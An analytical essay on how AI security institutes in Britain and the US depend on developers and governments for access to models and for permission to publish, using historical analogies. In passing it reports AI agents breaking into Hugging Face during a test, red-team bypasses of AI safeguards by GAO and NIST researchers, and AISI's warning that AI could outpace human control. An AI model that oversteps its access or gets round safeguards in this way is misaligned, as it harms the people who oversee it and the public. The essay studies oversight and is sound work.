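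Ordinary evaluators need protection as much as directors do, particularly at a young institute. Federal employees in their first year or so generally lack full civil service protection, and the layoffs of 2025 hit many of them. Most staff at an institute founded in November 2023 would have been fairly new. Congress could give technical evaluators full protection after a shorter trial period, during which managers would check their competence.

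Staff also need a way to disagree without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, a senior manager answers in writing, and the commission can publish the case if the employee wishes. An AI institute could use the same procedure when an evaluator thinks a colleague has rated a risk too low or too high. Because the procedure would cover honest disagreements as well as political ones, using it would not mark the evaluator as disloyal.

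A 2012 US law protects federal employees who report the censorship of research or technical information if they reasonably believe the censorship involves, for example, a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An order to delete a finding about a biological weapon might qualify, but replacing "can" with "may be able to" probably wouldn't. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, but Trump dismissed its head in February 2025. British civil servants can take a complaint under the Civil Service Code to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers. An American evaluator would have a more reliable channel if Congress let her take a complaint, including any classified material, directly to a bipartisan committee.

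## Dependence on AI companies for access

An evaluator with a secure job and adequate funding still can't test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. In Britain and the United States, developers grant access voluntarily. They can therefore influence an assessment through their control of access, without asking anyone to change the text.

### What evaluators need

Evaluators need access to a model early enough for its developer to fix the problems they find. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An early version may behave differently from the one the public gets, so evaluators also need to test the nearly finished model.

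Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an evaluator can't tell whether it is able to. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it versions that didn't refuse, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Some dangers arise inside the company before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. To study these dangers, evaluators need the company's internal logs of what its models did. They may also need to start testing sooner. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after its own staff were using the model widely.

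The time a company allows for testing also affects what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 test runs. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. If each run takes an hour and the company allows 20 at a time, she needs a little over six days. If the company gives her only three days, her chance falls to about 76 percent. If it also limits her to ten runs at a time, her chance falls to about 51 percent.

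The company hasn't refused a test in any of these cases. The evaluator can truthfully report that she found no problem, but readers will probably be more reassured than they should be. She can reduce this danger by reporting which version she tested, for how long, and what she requested but didn't receive.

### What is public about the agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. By 2024, a committee of MPs was worried about reports that AISI couldn't get access to some of them, according to Computer Weekly. AISI's access later improved. A minister said it had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2026, another minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release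 (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published the text of an access agreement, so outsiders don't know how long the agreements last or how much notice a company must give before ending one. A company may also be able to avoid a test without ending its agreement. When Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026, neither side said their cooperation was over.

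The confidentiality terms are also unknown, but their effects are visible in what governments withhold. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, declined to say, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Voters could not tell from his answer whether any company had refused. In the United States, even the existence of an agreement can be sensitive. In May 2026, White House officials told CAISI to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to Hindustan Times.

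Companies clearly see some findings early, because they fix the flaws. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, for example, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Sharing findings early is sensible, but the public can't tell whether companies may only correct errors and protect secrets or may also approve a report's wording, which would give them much more power. Narayan answered that AISI aims to publish results "where possible". The governments could clear this up by publishing their standard terms, which needn't reveal anything about a particular model.

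### Relying on someone else's source

Intelligence services often depend on foreign partners in a similar way. Germany's foreign intelligence service controlled access to Curveball, the Iraqi source who invented claims about biological weapons, and did not let the CIA question him until March 2004, a year after the invasion. American analysts had to judge him mainly from secondhand reports.

An intelligence service may also keep quiet to protect its supply of intelligence. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, went to court in Britain to obtain evidence that he had been mistreated. Foreign Secretary David Miliband opposed publishing seven paragraphs that summarized American intelligence, arguing that the United States might then share less. The Court of Appeal ordered their release in 2010, and Parliament later limited the courts' power to order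 such disclosures.

An AI evaluator has a similar reason for restraint. She may write a harsh report on a company's model in March and need access to its next model in June. Her position is worse in one respect, because the company is also the subject of her report, whereas Germany was not the subject of Curveball's claims. But companies need evaluators too. AISI's staff find flaws that developers have missed, and a company that turns them away may face awkward questions from customers and legislators. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access.

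### Test results in company documents

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Much of what the public knows about government testing comes from these cards and other company publications. The details about ChatGPT Agent, for example, come from Burges Salmon's summary of accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI, CAISI could exploit the two vulnerabilities about half the time before the company fixed them. Readers cannot tell whether CAISI also found a third that took months to fix.

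The company also decides how prominently to present a finding and whether to quote the evaluators' caveats. Some cards do include unflattering findings, such as vulnerabilities that AISI found. AISI can also publish its own account. It released its findings on the original Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

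CAISI lost much of this ability in June, when officials told it to stop publishing assessments. It has since published reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. So the public can read CAISI's criticism of GLM-5.2 but has to rely largely on OpenAI and Anthropic to learn CAISI's views on their own models. CAISI's published reports would give a lopsided picture even if it tested every model equally carefully.

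### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

The US export controls of June 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The episode unsettled other countries' testing institutes. In Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026), the head of South Korea's institute says that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked Washington to share relevant information earlier next time.

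On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. Just over a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

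AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then confirmed the main point in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. A European Commission spokesperson said that the EU's cybersecurity agency had just received Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access, but would not get 5.1 (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). De Zoete also wrote that AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

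On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior US official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not initially respond.

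There is therefore good evidence that the request was made, but neither government has acknowledged it on the record. The unnamed US official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing a model, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's earlier access to Mythos and Astra fits that claim only if US officials had tested those models first.

It is less certain that the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organizations, without saying why. It may have been following the White House's wishes, and it may also have wanted to limit access to a model with relaxed safeguards.

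In October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. But Argon, the only model he named, is Google's, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't say that testing had resumed, and ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, though he added that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

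AISI now depends on both AI companies and the US government for access to models, so it has to avoid offending either. Even a company that wants its model tested in Britain may have to wait for permission from the US government, which could grant or delay it for reasons unrelated to security.

### What companies want from government testing

Companies disagree about how much power government testers should have. In June, OpenAI published a policy proposal to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Meanwhile, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

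Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, according to Fortune (2026). The order created a voluntary review of models before release. President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, had imposed requirements on developers, PPC Land notes. The companies' praise shows that they accept voluntary testing, but they may not accept compulsory testing.

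British MPs asked AI companies about regulation on October 13. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be mandatory. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative said his company's priority was standards, and Meta's pointed to Britain's existing regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Wired he had wanted to expose these differences and show that self-regulation couldn't be trusted.

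De Zoete acknowledged at the same hearing that AISI can't stop a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would immediately investigate a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies and could pause a model it controlled. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if either presented convincing evidence (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). These promises are useful, but Anthropic would judge for itself whether the evidence against its own product was convincing.

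A company can also support regulation in general while favoring weak rules. Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. One critic, Nathan Calvin, says the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and isn't sure it would be better than no law. A legislator should therefore ask a company which specific powers it would give an evaluator.

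### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord that Trump and the AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 leaves safety controls to the companies, subject to internal and independent external reviews (Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026)). In December, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and reported these deadlines, according to CNA:

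- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for checking that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

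An auditor inside the company could see logs that AISI rarely gets, and could be there all year instead of for a few days before release. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. The published deadlines also do not specify who decides what the auditor may examine, who receives the report, or what happens if the company replaces an auditor after unfavorable findings.

Credit ratings show the danger of such dependence. Since the 1970s, companies that sell bonds have generally paid the agencies that rate those bonds. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it gave its highest rating in 2006. Poor forecasts of house prices were partly to blame, but the agencies also had good reason to rate generously, because a stricter agency could lose customers to its rivals.

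Shopping for an auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors independently has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. A company that picks one at random gets an undeserved pass 20 percent of the time. If the company can hear all three preliminary opinions and hire the auditor whose opinion it likes best, it gets an undeserved pass whenever at least one auditor misses the flaw, which happens about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³).

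### A clearinghouse or a legal right

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse to prevent this kind of shopping. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help fund them through industry fees, and assign them to companies. In 2010, the Senate voted for a similar system for some credit ratings. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

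An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a system can work. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some polluting factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. Auditors whom factories hired in the usual way often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than estimating the risk from an AI model, so rechecking AI risk assessments would probably be harder.

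The American proposal has two weaknesses. Companies could opt out of the fee system, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and according to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed such bodies to more partisan influence. A president who disliked strict auditors could press the clearinghouse to withdraw their accreditation. Congress could make that harder by requiring the clearinghouse to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

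In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a legal power to access models among the country's ten main gaps. To be useful, such a power would have to cover the model itself, versions without safeguards, relevant logs and a minimum testing period. Companies might respond by giving evaluators only what the law required, and evaluators would then lose informal help from engineers who know where a system is weak. A government could limit this risk by keeping the voluntary cooperation and using the legal power only when a company refuses.

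A British law would still have limited reach, since most leading developers are in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there. A company can hardly obey a British demand that its own government forbids, so Britain would need an agreement with Washington as well as a law. Ideally, the agreement would set a deadline for the American review, after which AISI could begin its own.

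## Who decides what is published

Even if an evaluator gets full access to a model and tests it well, nobody outside government may ever read her report. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have published a clear rule on who decides whether to release its AI institute's reports.

### Four release rules

Public bodies release their reports under four main rules:

- Host's discretion: the department that houses the body decides whether and when to release a report. It can withhold one without admitting that it exists.
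- Publication clearance: the body may publish once someone gives permission. The reviewer may look only for errors and secrets, or may also ask whether the report will embarrass anyone.
- The body's own decision: its head can publish without asking. Britain's Food Standards Agency has a power of this kind over its advice to ministers.
- A date fixed by law: the report has to come out by a known day whatever its contents, as budget forecasts do in some countries.

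Under the first two rules, a minister can stop a report by doing nothing. Under the third, she would have to persuade or replace the head of the body, and under the fourth, she would have to break the law or get it changed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and has no statutory right to publish, so formally it publishes at the department's discretion. In practice it seems to have considerable freedom over technical results. In July 2026 it published its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own website and promised to test Kimi K3 in the same way. Ministers take part in bigger releases. The government announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the report's evidence and mentioned growth and better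 public services. A minister who introduces a report can influence which finding newspapers lead with, even without changing the text.

Parliament also hears about AISI partly through ministers. In his 2025 letter, Kyle promised that he, rather than the institute, would keep both Houses informed of its work. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentary committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and then offered a date when members were away. This may have been poor administration rather than secrecy, but if AISI can't publish freely, Parliament should at least be able to question it easily.

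CAISI's position is closer to publication clearance. Editorial boards at its parent, NIST, review technical papers before publication, mainly for quality. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". The plan did not specify who would decide what was appropriate, and in June 2026 the White House made that decision.

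### The halt to CAISI's reports

In May 2026, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the classified benchmark of models' hacking skills. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. In the version of the story carried by Hindustan Times, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the administration was working closely together, but she neither denied nor explained the halt.

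A short halt can reasonably be defended. If one agency publishes scores while others are designing a secret test of the same skills, it might reveal something the others want to hide, or the two sets of results might confuse companies. But the order also started a dispute over agency responsibilities. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and a national security memo from the same period left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Nobody has reported that a particular finding prompted the halt. It would count as politicization only if officials wanted to hide or manage the findings for political reasons, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine whether they did.

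Members of both parties objected. On June 26, in *CAISI Letter*, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also pointed out that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. This is a large change from the earlier practice, in which a civilian laboratory published its results on a website.

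Five Democratic senators followed on August 3 with the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Their main concern was the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the company and the Commerce Department had spent 18 days resolving in private. They asked six senior officials what standards the government uses to restrict a model, what role each agency plays, including CAISI, and whether outside experts could take part in the tests. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

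Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, made the most direct request. On August 13 he asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide, by September 1, the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing the page about the testing agreements. The administration does not appear to have published an answer to any of the three letters. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House did not respond to its specific questions.

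The halt was no longer complete by the time Khanna wrote. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17. Six days later, CAISI and AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3, a week after the model came out. Officials may have lifted the halt or made an exception for Chinese models, but they have not publicly explained which.

The Kimi K3 report suggests an exception. It names the two Chinese models and gives separate results for each on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The report gives only a combined average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them (NIST). That average could come from two models that both reached 28.5 steps, or from one that reached 32 and another that reached 25, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between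 American models. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figure doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

CAISI's best-known reports of the previous year were also about Chinese models, so the halt did not create this imbalance on its own. Even on those models, though, CAISI seems to be publishing less about propaganda and censorship. Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing results on these subjects, which the Action Plan had asked for. Such results featured prominently in its 2025 DeepSeek report but are absent from its list of key findings on GLM-5.2. CAISI may have stopped running a test that was one-sided anyway, or it may have run the test and not published the results. Readers need to know which, because the second would mean that someone decided to withhold findings CAISI already had.

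A freedom of information request can sometimes force a document out, as it did with the Venezuela memo in 2025. This has worked less well for documents about AI testing. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

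### The report NIST kept back

In August 2025, WIRED revealed an unpublished NIST study of 139 ways around AI safeguards. Officials reportedly withheld it around the end of the Biden administration to avoid clashing with the incoming one. CAISI's staff received an instruction, but nobody has reported one in the NIST case.

The researchers who attacked the systems were also testing NIST's guidelines on AI risk. According to WIRED, they found some of the guidelines' categories too poorly defined to be useful in practice. This finding didn't embarrass any politician and would have helped companies trying to follow the guidelines, but it stayed unpublished with the rest of the results.

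The officials may also have guessed wrong about their new superiors. Trump's Action Plan called for a similar event, a government "hackathon" at which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. But it also called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's guidelines, so a report organized around the old guidelines might well have annoyed someone. Publication clearance makes this kind of guessing easy, because an official can be blamed for approving a report but is rarely asked why he didn't approve one.

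### What silence tells a reader

Selective release can badly mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and classifies every one correctly. Its superiors release 90 percent of the reassuring reports but only 30 percent of the alarming ones.

| | Safe models | Dangerous models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested | 80 | 20 | 20% |
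| Report published | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Report withheld | 8 | 14 | 64% |

Someone who reads all 78 published reports will conclude that about one model in 13 is dangerous, when the real figure is one in five.

A better-informed reader can learn something from a missing report, but she has to know that the test took place. If she knows that the institute tested a model and that its superiors prefer good news, she should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 64 percent. Suppose there are also 100 untested models, 20 of them dangerous, and she can't tell them from the tested ones. There are now 122 models without a report, 34 of them dangerous, so she should put the chance at only 28 percent. The page that disappeared in May mattered because it was one of the few public signs of whose models CAISI was testing, though it covered companies and not individual models.

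Under a total halt, a reader learns nothing from a missing report. Every model lacks one, so the chance for each stays at 20 percent, the reader's estimate before any testing. She is less informed than under selective release but also less likely to be misled. Since July, readers who don't notice that the models named in new reports are mostly Chinese have therefore been more likely to be misled than they were during the original halt.

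If the law requires the institute to publish every report, officials can no longer choose among them, and 20 of the 100 published reports are alarming. But if developers can refuse a test, they may do so when they expect an alarming report, since companies test their own models first and often have some idea of what an institute will find. If the developers of half the dangerous models refuse, the institute publishes 90 reports, and only 10 of them, or 11 percent, are alarming. That is still closer to the true figure of 20 percent than 7.7 percent is. The institute could give readers a more accurate picture by also listing the companies that refused, since in this example every refusal involves a dangerous model. Some real companies would have innocent reasons to refuse, such as a lack of time, so the list should include their explanations.

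### The bird flu studies

Doctors around the world rely on the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, a journal published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its authors have long needed clearance to publish. Scientists and career officials at the agency check a study's accuracy before publication, and political appointees usually stay out of the content.

That changed in January 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*. The new administration ordered a pause in communications across the federal health agencies, which it said it needed to staff its press team. The CDC journal skipped two issues. The pause held up three finished studies on bird flu, which covered infected pet cats in dairy workers' homes, wastewater, and antibodies in veterinarians who treat cattle. When the pause began to lift, political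 appointees and the agency's acting director refused repeated requests from career officials to publish the studies.

The acting director also relayed an order to publish something that week on the health risks of wildfires, days after Trump criticized California's Democratic governor for his handling of fires. Staff hurriedly found two studies, one on firefighters in Hawaii and the other on emergency room visits in Los Angeles. Several officials told CBS News that they complied because they feared for their jobs.

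The veterinarian study came out on February 13, a few weeks late. It found signs of recent infection in 3 of 150 veterinarians, and none of the three had reported symptoms. One of them practiced only in states with no known infected cattle, which suggested the virus had spread further than anyone had detected. A delay of a few weeks can matter when farms are deciding whom to test.

The officials could have had a harmless reason for the pause, since new administrations often want to see what their agencies are about to announce. But a pause with no end date lets them keep withholding reports after that reason no longer applies. CAISI's halt also had no clear end date, because it was supposed to last while the government implemented an executive order, and nobody outside the government could tell when that would be finished.

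The journal's weekly schedule gave the studies little protection. Once publication resumed, the administration could meet the schedule by publishing articles on wildfires instead of the bird flu studies. A law that only required an AI institute to publish a report every quarter would have the same weakness. The law has to set a deadline for each test, such as requiring a report within 60 days after the evaluators finish.

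### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's November 2026 warning reached the public much faster. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is a four-page briefing by AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It is dated Sunday, November 29, the day before Burnham appeared in front of the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees.

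The directors were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They warned that clear signs of it might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarizes a Politico report.

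The directors wrote that current safeguard techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This means that nobody has shown the techniques will work, which is a weaker claim than saying they will fail. The directors also hedged their main conclusion, that AI could outpace human control, by adding "though remain highly uncertain". Burnham kept those words when he read the conclusion to the committee, unlike the officials who repeated the reassurance about BSE without its warning.

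The published accounts of the letter give no probability for any of this, and a claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to refute. AISI's other research is easier to check. It had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. Other laboratories can test whether this growth continues.

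Burnham chose to publish the letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). 10 Downing Street posted it on the government's website on November 30, under Burnham's name and its own, and said he had asked AISI to release it that afternoon. AISI posted it on its blog the same day.

Burnham quickly announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries AISI's help. He called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be reached during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks that weekend. But the measures he announced would not legally oblige developers to let AISI test their models, and the transparency he asked of companies would remain voluntary.

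The episode is good evidence that AISI can tell a prime minister something alarming and that he may want everyone to read it. It is much weaker evidence that AISI is independent, because the letter supported what Burnham planned to do. The letter's date suggests that somebody prepared it with the hearing in mind. A harder test of independence would be a letter telling a prime minister that his cabinet committee was a waste of time, or that a model he had just welcomed to Britain was unsafe. Under the present arrangement, he could keep such a letter private.

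### Good reasons to wait

Sometimes a report should not come out immediately. If evaluators find a way to make a model help with cyberattacks, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the problem would help criminals. Security researchers deal with this by setting a deadline, which gives companies time to fix a flaw and a reason to do it promptly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

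Some AI flaws can be fixed quickly, as the two in ChatGPT Agent were. Others may have no complete fix, because a developer who blocks one jailbreak often leaves similar ones open. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall copies people have already downloaded. In these cases, waiting for a fix protects nobody, so evaluators should publish their conclusion without the prompts.

Developers also have real trade secrets, such as details of how they trained a model. An institute could give a developer ten working days to mark passages it considers secret, and then decide for itself which ones to remove. The developer should be able to object to the disclosure of its training methods, but not to a finding that its model is dangerous.

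If the institute or its department withholds a report for longer, it should publish a reason. A short entry in a public register would be enough if it gave the model, the date the evaluators finished, the reason for withholding the report and the date of the next review. Readers would then know that the model had been tested, and an official who wanted to suppress a report would have to put a false reason in writing.

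Attackers can learn where to look from a register entry that reads "withheld, unfixed flaw". The simplest remedy is to delay every report by the same period, such as 90 days, so that nobody can infer the result from the wait. But 90 days is a long time in AI. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after the model's release, and by three months many businesses would have installed the model. An institute could instead publish a one-page summary of every test within two weeks and the technical details after 90 days, or earlier if the developer has fixed the flaws.

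Officials can also fill a register with stock phrases. The "commercial and security sensitivities" that Narayan cited to MPs would fit almost any entry. Someone outside the department therefore needs to read the withheld reports and check the stated reasons against them. A small parliamentary committee could do this for reports withheld because of trade secrets or unfixed flaws, with the power to order publication when it finds a reason no longer applies.

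## Secret and public assessments

A government can write a classified report for officials and a shorter version for the public instead of withholding the report entirely. This lets it warn the public without helping an attacker, but it also makes the public easier to mislead, because very few people can compare the two versions.

### What each version can do

A classified assessment can combine test results with intelligence. Suppose evaluators find that a model can break into a certain make of water pump. Intercepted messages might show that a foreign hacking group is looking for a way into those pumps, and government records might show which cities use them. A minister who has all three facts understands the danger much better than one who has only the test result. But if the government published them, the group would learn where to attack and that somebody was reading its messages.

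The drawback of secrecy is that few people can check the work. Most officials who read it will lack the time or skill to examine the tests, and some will have a policy to defend. Errors that an outside statistician would quickly catch might go unnoticed for years.

A public assessment reaches many more readers than a secret one, including people who can repeat the tests and hospitals that can act on the warning. But it has to leave out some methods and sources, so readers must take part of it on trust. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published an assessment with such omissions in November 2026. In covert tests that spring, its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of four widely used AI systems and obtained information from each that could help someone carry out an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks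 During Testing* (2026), GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which results came from which system. It printed the developers' replies and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

Readers therefore learned both the finding and its main weakness, though they can't use the report to choose a safer system. GAO also described the size of the danger without describing the plans. It wrote that the details were not new, but that AI had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

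### Iraq's weapons in two versions

On October 1, 2002, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Three days later they released a public white paper on the same subject, about a week before Congress voted to authorize war. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a long report on prewar intelligence that compared the two texts. These were among the main differences:

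| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs in general | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical stockpile | An estimate of its size, introduced by "Although we have little specific information" | A similar estimate without that admission |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
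| Small drones | The Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq was building them mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of his dissent |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably not for a nuclear program | "Some" specialists thought so, with no agency named |

The committee concluded that by removing the caveats the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". It added that the agencies whose names were removed were widely regarded as the leading experts on the disputed points. The Energy Department knows about the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and the Air Force flies drones. A reader who knew who the dissenters were would have given their doubts much more weight than one who knew only that "some" specialists disagreed.

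Most of these changes are small enough to pass for ordinary editing. An editor might cut "we judge that" from any sentence to shorten it, but the phrase marked the judgment as an opinion, and without it readers would take the sentence as fact. The addition about the US homeland is harder to explain as editing, because it made the threat sound closer to American readers than the classified wording did.

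The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons, so the differences between the classified estimate and the public white paper don't prove politicization. A white paper faithful to the estimate would also have been wrong, since Iraq had no stockpiles, but it would have shown the public how little evidence there was. The government did not release the estimate's key judgments until July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

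### The American shift toward secrecy

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed two documents that moved the testing of AI models toward the security agencies. They are Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on the use of AI in national security. Neither requires anyone to report test results to Congress.

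| | Executive Order 14409 (June 2) | NSPM-11 (June 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Agencies must build a classified process for testing models' advanced hacking skills | A classified annex within 90 days; standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels" |
| Sharing with companies | Assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing intelligence on threats and joint mock attacks |
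| Reporting to Congress | No requirement | No requirement |
| Role of CAISI | Not named; its parent, NIST, is consulted | Neither CAISI, NIST nor the Commerce Department is named |

The order is not entirely clear about who decides what sharing is appropriate. Senator Budd thought it was the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The sentence after the one about sharing does assign "such a determination" to the director, but the phrase more naturally refers to deciding which models are powerful enough to be covered.

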